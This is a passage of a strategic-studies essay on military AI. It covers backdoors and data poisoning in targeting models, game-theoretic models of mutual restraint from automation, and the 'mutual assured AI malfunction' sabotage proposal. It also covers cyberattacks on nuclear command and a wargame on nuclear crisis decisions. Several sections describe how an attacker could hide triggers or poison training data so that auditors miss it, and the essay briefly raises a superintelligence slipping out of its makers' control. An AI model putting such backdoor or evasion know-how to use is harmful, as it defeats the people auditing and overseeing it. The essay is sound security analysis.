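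That September Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's Defense Ministry, after the Guardian reported that the unit was using them to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Michael, the Pentagon official, feared that a supplier might withdraw its technology during a war, and Microsoft openly did so. The unit lost access to the services, but Microsoft did not secretly change how they behaved. According to the Guardian, the unit planned to move the data to Amazon. So the withdrawal seems to have led the unit to another supplier, rather than back to doing the work by hand.

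### The UN principle and what officers trust

The nearest thing to an international rule on tampering is one of 11 guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. States endorsed the principles in 2019, after talks in a United Nations group of experts. This one says that states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security and other safeguards, including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". It also mentions the danger that terrorists might obtain the weapons.

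The principle is useful evidence that officials in the United States, China and Russia had at least thought about the problem, because all three states accepted it. But governments can comply by merely considering safeguards such as encryption, and then field a weapon without them. The experts have kept meeting, but Tan reports that they have not produced the binding treaty that the UN hoped to conclude by 2026, partly because states still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

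Researchers have better evidence on how far officers trust AI than on how far they fear tampering. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, surveyed American officers at two war colleges and found that their trust depended on a combination of how a system worked, what it was for and who oversaw it. This fits with Kahn and colleagues' finding that West Point cadets relied on an algorithm's advice less readily than the public did.

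Neither result shows whether officers would treat a suspected backdoor differently from ordinary errors. To separate the two fears, researchers could give two groups of officers the same targeting tool, with the same record of accuracy, and tell only one group that auditors had been unable to rule out tampering. They could then offer that group a different supplier, a monitor or a second audit. If most officers went back to using the tool after one of these offers, fear of tampering would have changed what was bought without much reducing delegation.

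### Why restraint is hard to interpret

Militaries keep the most useful evidence secret. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). A military that found a backdoor would have even more reason to keep quiet, since the attacker would learn from an announcement that the method had worked and that it was time to try another.

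Most limits also have several causes, any one of which might be enough. Lawyers may object to an autonomous drone because nobody would answer for its mistakes, engineers because it confuses tractors with tanks, and security staff because a foreign company trained its model. If the army rejects the drone, all three groups can believe they stopped it. One way to test whether fear of compromise is behind a limit is to ask if the limit would disappear once engineers could prove that nobody had tampered with the system. With that proof, the ban on DeepSeek might become harder to justify, but the lawyers' and engineers' objections to the drone would remain, and so would nearly every objection to letting AI launch nuclear weapons.

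Public caution is weak evidence that a state fears hidden compromise when the caution requires no sacrifice. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a state seriously fears hidden compromise. If 95% of states with that fear would promise human control of nuclear launch, and 90% of the others would too, the promise should raise the observer's estimate only to about 51%. Giving up a useful capability would be much stronger evidence. If 20% of fearful states would shelve a working targeting system in wartime, but only 2% of the others would, seeing a state do so should raise the estimate from 50% to about 91%. These percentages are illustrative, but almost all the public evidence is of caution that requires no sacrifice.

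Congress may soon have better evidence. Since 2025 the Pentagon has had to notify the defense committees within 30 days whenever it waives Directive 3000.09, and to explain why in an unclassified notice. It must also report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. If a notice showed that officials had waived a weapon's review despite unresolved doubts about its integrity, that would be strong evidence against the idea that such doubts hold states back. But these rules cover weapons that go ahead, and an official who rejects one for fear of a backdoor doesn't have to notify Congress. The cases that would best support the hypothesis are therefore the most likely to stay secret.

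## Can shared vulnerability keep rivals from automating?

Two rivals could both keep war decisions in human hands if each seriously doubted its own AI and knew that the other did too. This would fail if either side trusted its AI. It would also be hard to create on purpose, because a state that proves it can tamper with a rival's AI helps the rival fix it. Deterrence theorists have argued since the 1950s that some kinds of vulnerability make war less likely, but a backdoor in a military AI system mostly invites attack.

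### Exposed cities and exposed forces

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that many Western writers were far too optimistic in believing that hydrogen bombs had made a major war almost impossible. A country can deter a nuclear attack only if it can strike back after suffering one. To do that, its forces must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy their targets. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten old bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter even an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were in strong shelters at ten separate places, a bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving.

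In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) used a gunfight in the Old West to explain what this meant for the stability of a rivalry. Either man can kill the other, but the one who shoots first survives, so both have a reason to shoot early. If each were sure to live long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by shooting first. Schelling concluded that measures against surprise attack should protect weapons rather than people. A missile submarine that nobody can find threatens the enemy's cities but can safely wait. If bombers would not survive an attack on their airfield, their owner is tempted to use them early, and the enemy is tempted to strike even earlier.

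In this theory, exposed cities serve as hostages. Each side can destroy the other's cities at any time but gains nothing by striking first, because the other side would retaliate with its protected weapons.

A command or targeting system with a backdoor is much more like the exposed bombers. An enemy that can blind the system would gain most by doing so at the start of an attack, and would lose the chance if the owner found the backdoor first. In a nuclear force, the backdoor could stop the order to retaliate from getting through. So relying on a compromised system makes a state a more tempting target. This kind of vulnerability can help keep the peace only before then, by persuading states not to rely on such systems at all.

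Wohlstetter also criticised commentators who thought uncertainty alone would prevent war. A defender may not know which of its forces would work, but an attacker can study their weaknesses and choose when to strike. A backdoor makes the uncertainty even more one-sided, because the attacker knows it exists and the owner can only suspect it.

### A game between two doubtful states

Suppose two rival states must each decide whether to automate their war decisions or leave them to people. If both leave them to people, each scores 3. A state that automates alone scores 4 because it can act faster, and its rival scores 0. If both automate, neither gains an advantage and both have less time to catch mistakes, so each scores 2. A state that automates also subtracts *c* from its score. *c* is the expected loss from compromise, which is the residual doubt multiplied by the loss used in the earlier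 rule for a single state. The scores are illustrative.

| | Rival leaves decisions to people | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| State leaves decisions to people | 3 | 0 |
| State automates | 4 − *c* | 2 − *c* |

A state gains 1 − *c* by automating if its rival holds back, and 2 − *c* if its rival automates. Its best choice therefore depends on whether *c* is below 1, between 1 and 2, or above 2.

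| Example | What each state does | Score for each state |
|---|---|---|
| *c* = 0.5 | Automates, whatever the rival does | 1.5 |
| *c* = 1.5 | Does whatever it expects the rival to do | 3 if both hold back, 0.5 if both automate |
| *c* = 2.5 | Leaves decisions to people, whatever the rival does | 3 |

When *c* is 0.5, both states automate and score 1.5, although each would score 3 if both held back. When *c* is 1.5, mutual restraint and mutual automation are both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone. Less trustworthy machines can therefore leave both rivals better off, but only if both hold back. If they don't, both still automate, with less trustworthy machines than before.

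Better audits can leave both states worse off. If both learned to check their models more thoroughly and *c* fell from 1.5 to 0.5, restraint would end and each state's score would fall from 3 to 1.5, even though its AI had become safer. Neither could safely stop working on audits, since the other might succeed first. Schelling described the same problem in submarine detection. The United States had to research detection methods in case the Soviet Union discovered one that Americans didn't know about, but it had reason to hope that no such method existed.

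In the middle range, each state needs some confidence that the other will leave its decisions to people. If *r* is the chance that the rival does so, a state should do the same when *r* is greater than 2 − *c*. That threshold is 50% when *c* is 1.5 and 90% when *c* is 1.1.

States have sometimes restrained themselves this way without a treaty. In his 1960 essay *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, Schelling (2005) pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing anything. Neither could inspect the other, but each probably expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. The pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

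Restraint in automation would be harder to observe. A large nuclear explosion leaves signs that other countries can detect, whereas an army can automate its targeting with a software update and keep the same officers at the same desks. The army might not even know it had done so if its officers had gradually stopped checking the machine's recommendations. A state that can't see what its rival is doing will struggle to be 90% sure, or perhaps even 50% sure, that the rival is holding back.

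The result also depends on the scores. If automating alone were worth 5 instead of 4, the middle range would disappear. Both states would automate if *c* were below 2, and neither would if *c* were above 2. The game also doesn't show that restraint prevents wars, because two states that leave every decision to people can still fight each other.

### When the two sides disagree about the danger

Rivals are unlikely to agree on *c*. In the earlier audit example, two officials who started with different levels of suspicion ended with doubts of 0.04% and 4.5%. If a compromise would mean a loss of 100, one would put *c* at 0.04 and the other at 4.5, which are at opposite ends of the game's range.

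The table shows what happens if each state knows the other's estimate.

| State A's estimate of *c* | State B's estimate of *c* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | A automates, and B follows to avoid falling behind |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | A automates alone, and B scores 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | Both hold back or both automate |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | B holds back, so A can safely do the same |

A confident rival can push a moderately doubtful state to automate, while a very doubtful rival can help it hold back. Fear on one side is not enough to stop a confident rival from automating. In the second row, B's caution doesn't slow A at all and leaves B at a serious disadvantage.

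A may also be overestimating its security. If its true loss were 2.5, automating alone would give it 1.5, half of what it would have had under mutual restraint, and B would be worse off too.

States must also guess each other's estimates, which can make a modest fear much larger. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) studied a similar "multiplier" effect, in which each side fears attack partly because it knows the other is afraid too.

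Suppose each state thinks there is a 25% chance that its rival puts *c* at 0.5, a 25% chance that it puts it at 1.2, and a 50% chance that it puts it at 1.3. Each also knows that its rival reasons in the same way. A state at 0.5 automates whatever it expects its rival to do. A state at 1.2 would hold back if it were more than 80% sure that its rival would, but it can be at most 75% sure, so it automates. A state at 1.3 needs to be only 70% sure, so it could still hold back if only confident rivals, those at 0.5, automated. But rivals at 1.2 also automate, out of fear, which leaves at most a 50% chance of restraint, so the state at 1.3 automates too. Every state therefore automates, although three-quarters of them would have held back if they had been sure that their rivals would.

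Rivals can't easily solve this by telling each other how much they distrust their own AI systems. Each side has a reason to exaggerate its doubts, because a rival that believes them may hold back while the other side automates alone. An honest admission is also risky because it reveals to an enemy where to attack.

### Why an attacker can't easily deter with a secret

A state might instead try to raise its rival's doubts by revealing that it can tamper with the rival's AI. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, explain why this seldom works. Nuclear weapons make good threats because showing them to an enemy hardly weakens them. The Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square because even an enemy that had studied them could not be sure of stopping every one. Hacking, however, depends on the victim not knowing how the attacker got in, so revealing it can help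 the victim shut the attacker out. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

An attacker that describes its access in enough detail to be believed usually gives the victim enough information to remove it. If it gives no details, the victim can't tell the threat from a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that hacking is much better for winning a war than for warning an enemy not to start one.

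CANOPY WING was an alleged American programme from the Cold War, known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. It reportedly included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to use computer-simulated voices to send false orders to Soviet submarines. These tricks would probably have worked only once, as part of a much larger attack. Boasting about them beforehand would have given the Soviet Union time to change its procedures.

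A backdoor in a large AI model could be a partial exception. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that a victim can't always remove an intrusion quickly. The owner of a large model can't be certain of removing a backdoor even after learning about it. An attacker could plant several triggers and reveal one to prove its claim. The owner could block that trigger but would have good reason to distrust the rest of the model.

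A military that found a backdoor could still fix the problem easily. It would probably repair or replace the model and carry on, as Iran did after Stuxnet. The attacker would have gained only a delay and given up access that might have decided a war.

### Could a state spread suspicion on purpose?

General suspicion doesn't have this problem, because a state can worry about a rival's hackers without learning their methods. Gartzke and Lindsay think a reputation for skilful hacking may create "a degree of paranoia" in potential enemies. They believe the United States probably gained some of this benefit from the exposure of Stuxnet and Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance. But neither disclosure was a deliberate strategy, and the leaks destroyed methods that the NSA had spent years developing.

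According to CSIS's *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, many people believe that American cyberattacks caused some of North Korea's missile tests to fail in 2017, though no concrete evidence has emerged. CSIS argues that this suspicion alone forces leaders to take possible sabotage into account. Yet North Korea kept testing and launched its first intercontinental missiles that same year.

North Korea's later policy suggests that such fears might even encourage automation. In 2022 it declared that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately", according to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute. North Korea didn't say that a machine would order the strike, and fear of an attack on the country's leaders explains the declaration at least as well as fear of hacking. But the declaration resembles the Soviet reasoning behind Dead Hand.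 A state that spread general alarm about hacking could easily provoke this response instead of restraint.

Suspicion would slow a rival's automation only if the rival doubted its AI models specifically. A state could create that doubt by leaking hints that its agents had poisoned training data, or by leaving false signs of tampering for auditors to find. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that false alarms can give a hacker an unearned advantage, because the victim may behave as if it had lost control. But investigating a false alarm can uncover real weaknesses, and a rival that had found several false alarms would be less likely to believe the next one.

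The game also suggests that a state would rarely spread suspicion for the sake of mutual restraint. Suppose a state puts its own *c* at 0.5 and spreads rumours that raise its rival's estimate from 0.5 to 1.5. The rival will still automate, because it knows the first state will. If the rumours raise the rival's estimate to 2.5, the rival will hold back, but the first state will then automate alone and score 3.5. So a state that trusts its own AI would spread rumours to gain an advantage, and a rival that realised this would have good reason to dismiss them.

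Such a campaign would have other drawbacks. Allies that used the same commercial models would hear the same rumours, and might drop American suppliers, as some considered dropping the F-35 in 2025. The state's own commanders might wonder whether an enemy had done the same to them. The rival would probably spend more on audits and domestic suppliers, which would slow it for a few years but could leave it with AI it trusted more than before.

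Gartzke and Lindsay give another reason to expect little restraint. They agree that states may behave more cautiously if they fear that their nuclear deterrent is incomplete, but they expect states with compromised systems to underestimate their vulnerability, because a successful attacker leaves no sign that would alarm them.

### Would interdependence restrain attackers?

A state might also leave a rival's AI alone because sabotage would hurt the attacker too. Schneider counts the political scientist Joseph Nye among the scholars who think interdependence encourages restraint in cyberspace. Nye argues that a state may choose not to attack, even if the target can't defend itself or retaliate, because the attacker benefits from the status quo.

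In 2009, China's armed forces urged the government to sell some of its huge dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling weapons to Taiwan. The central bank objected that this would impose large costs on China, and the government sided with the bank. An attack on the American power grid would also hurt China, because its economy depends partly on trade with the United States.

This restraint has limits. North Korea trades so little that it has much less to lose, and trade with the United States didn't stop Japan from attacking Pearl Harbor in 1941. The American embargo on exports to Japan added to the pressure for war, because Japanese leaders feared their country would grow weaker the longer they waited.

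Interdependence is also weak protection against backdoors. Rivals share parts of the AI supply, including public web pages, open datasets and models anyone can download, so an enemy that crudely corrupted one of these could damage its own systems. But an attacker knows which files it has poisoned and can leave them out of its own training data. It can also choose a trigger that appears only on its own tanks, so the backdoor doesn't affect the civilian economy on which both countries depend.

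If interdependence did restrain attackers, it would give states more reason to automate, because fewer attacks would mean a lower *c*. Promises not to tamper would have the same effect. CSIS recommends that nuclear states pledge not to launch cyberattacks on each other's nuclear systems. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that these states might one day treat some tampering with very advanced AI linked to nuclear weapons as off limits, for fear of destroying the safeguards that keep the AI under control.

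Promises not to tamper with each other's systems could still be worthwhile, because tampering with a nuclear warning system could kill millions of people. But if rivals were holding back from automation only because they feared sabotage, a believable promise would remove their reason to hold back, so they would need to agree on limits to automation at the same time.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

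The best-known proposal for using AI's vulnerability as a deterrent is about building AI rather than using it in war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

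The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises the argument for deterrence by sabotage. A state that built superintelligence would either control it and be able to threaten its rivals' security, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and the threat of sabotage might be enough to stop a state from trying.

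*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage is realistic. The most advanced AI needs data centres so large and hot that states can't easily put them underground, its chips come from fragile supply chains, and most AI companies have poor security. The secrecy problem applies to a threat to corrupt a training run through a secret flaw in a company's network, because the warned company could find and fix the flaw, but it doesn't apply to a threat to bomb a data centre, because a warning doesn't let the owner make the building safe from missiles.

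MAIM relies on striking before a rival succeeds, unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliating after an attack. By Schelling's standard, a project invites an early attack if it could soon disarm other countries but they can still destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that this danger exists but say the race to superintelligence creates it, with or without MAIM. They want states to make the danger more manageable by agreeing on which activities would provoke sabotage, starting with milder responses, and allowing inspections.

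Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection from Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and colleagues that a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may carry on and hope to escape sabotage. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to a state and the project would cost 10. If sabotage would destroy the project but do no other harm, the state should continue whenever it sees more than a 10% chance of escaping sabotage.

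Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would also have to pay for protection, and that its rivals would respond more severely as it went on. This helps if the extra punishment is large. If failure would also bring 50 worth of further damage, the state in the example should continue only if it thinks its chance of success is above 40%. But threatening greater punishment also raises the risk of war if the state continues anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM could still be useful if it only slowed a project or pushed it towards less dangerous methods, a more modest aim than preventing superintelligence.

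Another dispute is over whether rivals would know when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", when AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks this stage could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have the transition taking months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines.

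They also argue that red lines needn't be precise. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has used one to take down its power grid. That is weak evidence, because potential attackers may have lacked the ability or had no reason to try.

The Modern War Institute essay explains why it could be hard to spot an AI project crossing a critical threshold. In 1949 American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles that revealed the first Soviet nuclear test, and even then some senior American officials refused to believe it. An AI project would probably leave no comparable sign. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, also warns that sudden advances could catch rivals by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility increases the danger of conflict, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence.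 MAIM therefore need not make the problem worse, but rivals might still see too little for it to work.

Even if MAIM worked, it would do little to keep today's AI out of war. A state could give up superintelligence and still let existing models choose its targets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't ask states to avoid this, and they urge the use of AI in weapons and in command and control.

The two parts of their strategy may also conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect AI development so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. If the same companies and data centres also produce military models, weaker protection would make those models easier to poison. A state that followed both pieces of advice would give AI a larger part in its war decisions while leaving its enemies a way to tamper with that AI.

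## What does doubt about one's own systems do in a crisis?

A state that suspects during a crisis that an enemy has compromised its systems may become more cautious, or it may hand launch authority to junior officers and machines. The best evidence for both comes from a wargame in which 580 people handled a nuclear crisis. Teams that knew an enemy could cut off their nuclear command often held back, but many also planned to automate retaliation or delegate it in advance. Teams that believed they could disable the enemy's command took the greatest risks.

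### Four choices

Suppose a state uses an AI model to combine satellite and radar data into one picture of possible attacks. During a confrontation with a nuclear rival, its security staff find an intruder in the network that supplies the model's data. Before adopting the model, the state could have ordered another audit or changed suppliers. Now it may have only hours to decide among four main choices.

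A state that doubts its model could switch it off and return to slower human control, with analysts reading the sensor data themselves. A backdoor in the model could then no longer affect the decision, although a tampered sensor could still mislead the analysts. This also requires people who know how to do the job. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rejected a computer's warning of incoming American missiles. Depp and Scharre (2024) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* that he found the number of missiles suspiciously low and that early-warning radars had not picked them up.

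The state could also wait, keeping the model running but taking no irreversible step on its advice. Waiting would give staff time to find out whether the intruder had changed anything, but it would leave the state exposed if an attack was coming.

A frightened government might instead strike before it loses command of its forces. In an essay for the Carnegie Moscow Center, the Russian analyst Vassily Kashin warns that a successful cyberattack could cause panic and provoke a counterstrike, because the victim would fear that its control system was about to fail.

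Finally, the state could delegate authority in advance to officers lower in the chain of command or to an automatic system like the Soviet Dead Hand. The enemy could then no longer prevent retaliation by cutting the leaders off from their forces, but more people or machines could start a nuclear war by mistake.

### When doubt makes a first strike tempting

A state's temptation to strike first depends on what it doubts about its command system. If the system may already have failed, an attack that relies on it may fail too. If the system works now but the enemy could switch it off later, the state has a reason to use it soon.

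Suppose, for illustration, that a state loses nothing if it avoids war, 40 if it starts a war with a working system, 60 if it suffers the first blow with a working system, and 100 if it fights without one.

| What the state believes about its system | Chance it works if the state strikes first | Chance it works if the enemy strikes first | Striking first looks better if the chance of an enemy attack is above |
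|---|---|---|---|
| It is sound | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| It may already have failed | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| It works, but the enemy can switch it off | 100% | 0% | 40% |

A suspected backdoor could put a state in either of the last two rows, because the state can't tell whether the enemy has already used it or is holding it in reserve. If both sides could retaliate with nuclear weapons, striking first would prevent much less damage. With losses of 95, 97 and 100, the state should wait in all three cases if it put the chance of an enemy attack at 95% or less.

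Schneider has called a related problem the capability/vulnerability paradox. Digital systems make armed forces more effective, so the forces come to depend on them, and an enemy gains more by attacking those systems. In a crisis, the enemy has a reason to disable the systems early, and the owner has a reason to act while they still work. A very good AI command system could therefore be more dangerous in a crisis than a mediocre one that nobody relied on.

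Leaders may also misjudge how likely an attack is. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) points out that the victim often can't tell whether an intruder is spying or preparing an attack, since both begin by gaining access to a network. A state could respond to ordinary espionage by striking first.

Finding an intruder is weak evidence of an imminent attack if rivals constantly spy on each other. Suppose leaders put the chance of an imminent attack at 10%, and would find an intruder 80% of the time before an attack and 40% of the time otherwise. Finding one should raise their estimate only to about 18%, well below even the 40% in the table. But frightened leaders might not reason this way. Acton (2020) argues in *Cyber Warfare and Inadvertent Escalation* that fear of cyberattacks could create pressure to use nuclear weapons before losing them, regardless of how well the attacks would work.

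Cyber operations against nuclear command, control and communications systems might not work very well. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* stresses how hard it is to get into these systems from a distance and control them covertly. But it also warns that attempts to do so can confuse decisions and disrupt the organisations that run nuclear forces.

### How the shape of a network matters

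Schneider distinguishes three ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear use. In deliberate escalation, leaders use nuclear weapons as part of their strategy, perhaps because they expect to lose a conventional war. In inadvertent escalation, neither side plans to use nuclear weapons, but a conventional attack makes one side believe it must. In accidental use, nobody decides to start a nuclear war, but someone misunderstands an order or a safety mechanism fails.

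Schneider argues that which of these is most likely depends on how a state has built its nuclear network. The network consists of nodes, such as sensors, data centres and command posts, and links between them. The internet has so many small nodes and alternative routes that it keeps working after losing many of them at random. A network with a few large hubs is more efficient and easier to control, but can collapse after losing one or two. It also matters whether the network is entangled, meaning that nuclear and conventional forces share parts of it.

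| | A few large hubs with few links | Many small nodes with many links |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Highest chance of inadvertent use | Highest chance of accidental use |
| Separate from conventional forces | Highest chance of deliberate use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

A nuclear network that is separate from conventional forces and has only a few hubs most encourages a deliberate attack, because the attacker knows what it is hitting and can be fairly sure that the damage will spread. If conventional forces share those hubs, an enemy may attack one to win a conventional battle and unintentionally damage the nuclear network. If they share many nodes, a single attack will probably do less harm, but the network becomes so complicated that its own operators may not understand what has gone wrong.

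*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton 2018) argues that China or Russia would have strong incentives to attack American early-warning systems in a conventional war, because those systems also help the United States fight such wars. Even a limited attack could weaken the United States' ability to see nuclear missiles coming. American leaders might then mistake a conventional attack for preparation for a nuclear one, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning".

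They might also fear losing their chance to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before the enemy could launch them, which Acton calls the "damage-limitation window". He later added that such an operation would almost certainly fail against China or Russia, but that leaders might still hesitate to give up the option, partly because they might not understand how badly it would go. Hacking would add another danger, because the victim could mistake spying on a shared system for an attempt to destroy it.

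AI makes entanglement harder to avoid. Shanahan writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems, and that a huge number of other military networks feed into them or could. A model that an army bought to find tanks could therefore end up informing nuclear commanders, even if nobody had approved it for that purpose.

### Attacks on trust

Schneider concludes that the most dangerous cyberattacks are those that undermine people's trust in their data. Modern warning networks have so many sensors that disabling one does little damage, and software can often recognise and discard false readings from a single sensor. But the data come together in a few processing centres. An attacker could cut a centre's power, but it should have a generator, and its encrypted links would be very hard to break into. Schneider considers it more dangerous to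 alter the data or insert false information, because operators who discovered even a small manipulation might no longer trust anything the centre produced.

In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Schneider gave an example from her own career. In the early 2000s, as a junior American officer in South Korea, she had to watch a screen and call a general if North Korea seemed to be attacking. When a track moved south, a more experienced colleague could explain that only a few sensors were working at that hour and that they tended to malfunction in certain ways. Schneider could then ignore that track and still trust the rest of the picture. With today's far more numerous sensors, she thought she would believe either everything or nothing.

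A large AI model makes this doubt worse because operators have little idea which part to distrust. An officer who knows that one radar is faulty can ignore it, but an officer who hears that a model may have a backdoor can't tell which of its outputs are affected. Depp and Scharre offer a partial remedy. If a model detects that a missile is taking on fuel, it should report "fueling", which an analyst can check against other evidence, rather than "preparing to launch", which is a conclusion that may not follow.

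Schneider's framework consists of untested hypotheses, and there has been no nuclear war since 1945 to check them against. She expects manipulated data to make accidental nuclear use much more likely, which fits poorly with evidence she cites that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when they suspect hacking. If that caution holds, an operator who stops trusting the data may well do nothing.

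An operator who doubts the data may fail to respond to a real alarm, but believing false data is probably more dangerous. In the interview, Schneider said she had become more worried about misplaced certainty, partly because AI products tend to make users feel confident.

### What 115 teams did in a simulated crisis

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested how people respond to such threats. They ran the same game with 115 teams at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. About 71% of the players were American, and 56% described themselves as senior professionals with at least 15 years' experience. Only 16% said they had nuclear expertise.

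Teams of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state. In the first scenario, a rival of equal strength stirred up an uprising in a border region, took control of the region and threatened to defend it with nuclear weapons. In the second, the rival invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Each team wrote a plan for each scenario, but nobody played the rival, so no team faced the consequences of its plans.

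The researchers randomly varied two pieces of information given to the teams. Some teams learned that the rival could probably use a cyberattack to stop them from launching nuclear weapons, and that it was unclear how to fix the weakness. Some learned that they could do the same to the rival. The two descriptions were almost identical, and both left it uncertain how long the effect would last.

| Could the team attack the rival's NC3? | Could the rival attack the team's NC3? | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
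|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 41% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 38% | 11% |
| No | Yes | 28% | 0% |
| No | No | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, only teams that could attack the rival's command system used them. That was roughly nine teams, if the four groups were about equal in size. If the ability to attack made no difference, the chance that all nine would have had that ability is about 1 in 500. The gap between 21% and 11% is much weaker evidence, since it may be a difference of three teams.

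Players who knew that their own command system was vulnerable often said that this held them back. Among teams that were vulnerable and could not attack the rival's system, 60% of players in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability had led to more nuclear restraint. Some doubted that their weapons would work, and one said they "thought NC3 might be compromised". In terms of the earlier table, these players acted as if their system might already have failed, although the researchers had told them only that the rival could attack it.

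But the game can't show that vulnerability reduced nuclear use below its normal level, because the teams with neither a weakness nor a weapon didn't use nuclear weapons either. In the first scenario, vulnerable teams also put their forces on alert exactly as often as those teams did. The evidence for restraint therefore comes mainly from what players said about their decisions.

Vulnerability also led many teams to delegate nuclear launch to lower commanders or plan to automate it, so that the rival could not stop them from retaliating. Some hoped that announcing this would deter an attack. One team decided that its commanders should launch nuclear weapons in response to either a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on NC3. Under that plan, a cyberattack, or a software fault that a commander mistook for one, could have started a nuclear war.

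Teams that could attack the rival's system were more confident than their instructions justified. In the second scenario, 82% of those whose own systems were not vulnerable launched the cyberattack, as did 92% of those whose systems were. More than 30% of the teams that had no such weapon put one in their plans anyway.

Many teams used the cyberattack to support a counterforce campaign, an attempt to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. Of the 43 teams that described such campaigns in the second scenario, 19 combined the cyberattack with other kinds of attack, while only four planned other attacks without it.

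A rival can exploit a compromise in a state's systems, so the compromise can make the victim more cautious and the attacker bolder. If the compromise stays hidden, the victim doesn't become more cautious. The attacker is then in the position of the teams in the first row of the table, while the victim believes it is in the position described in the last row.

The game was about losing the ability to launch, not about an AI model giving bad advice. The researchers also deliberately made the cyberattack far more powerful than a real one is likely to be. Players knew that a weakness existed, whereas leaders who suspected a backdoor might argue about whether there was one. The game therefore supports the general idea that people can respond to doubt with restraint, but it offers little evidence of what they would do if their only warning system were a model they no longer trusted.

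### Why most hacking doesn't escalate

Other research suggests that hacking rarely makes a crisis more violent. Schneider reviews studies of real cyber incidents, cyber operations during conventional wars, other wargames and survey experiments, and reports that none links hacking to more violent crises. One possible reason is that people react less emotionally to hacking than to bombs. The Cato Institute judges that cyber operations have not escalated conflicts so far, but warns that more aggressive American policies could change this.

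This record is reassuring about ordinary hacking, but it includes no known case of an attack on nuclear command leading a state towards nuclear use. A government that barely reacts to the theft of personnel files might react very differently if its missile warning screens went blank.

Experiments on AI itself are scarcer. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on crisis games run in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The researchers varied what players knew about how far a rival had adopted AI, and found no observable effect on strategy. But the players were uncertain about the rival's AI, not their own. The researchers could learn more about hidden compromise by telling half the players, midway through the game, that someone might have tampered with their side's AI.

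### Would leaders be cautious?

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives reasons to expect caution. Armed forces want their weapons to work, test them thoroughly and dislike giving up control. Leaders also want to keep their options open in a crisis, so they have good reason not to let a machine commit them to nuclear war. Horowitz writes that if AI is risky, its risks may make decision-makers more careful about where they use it.

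In Horowitz's account, people first trust a new technology too much, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves. Early users may miss errors because they overrate the machine. After accidents make them suspicious, they may ignore a model that could have helped them spot a false alarm. He suggests that a little too much suspicion could still be useful in missile warning because it would encourage officers to check.

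Horowitz expects states that are sure they could retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack to take fewer risks with AI, while more vulnerable states such as North Korea, or even Pakistan, may be tempted to automate. This fits the wargame, in which teams turned to automation because they feared losing the ability to retaliate. So the states most afraid of compromise may be the least able to respond patiently. But Horowitz stresses that it is too early to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI affects nuclear stability.

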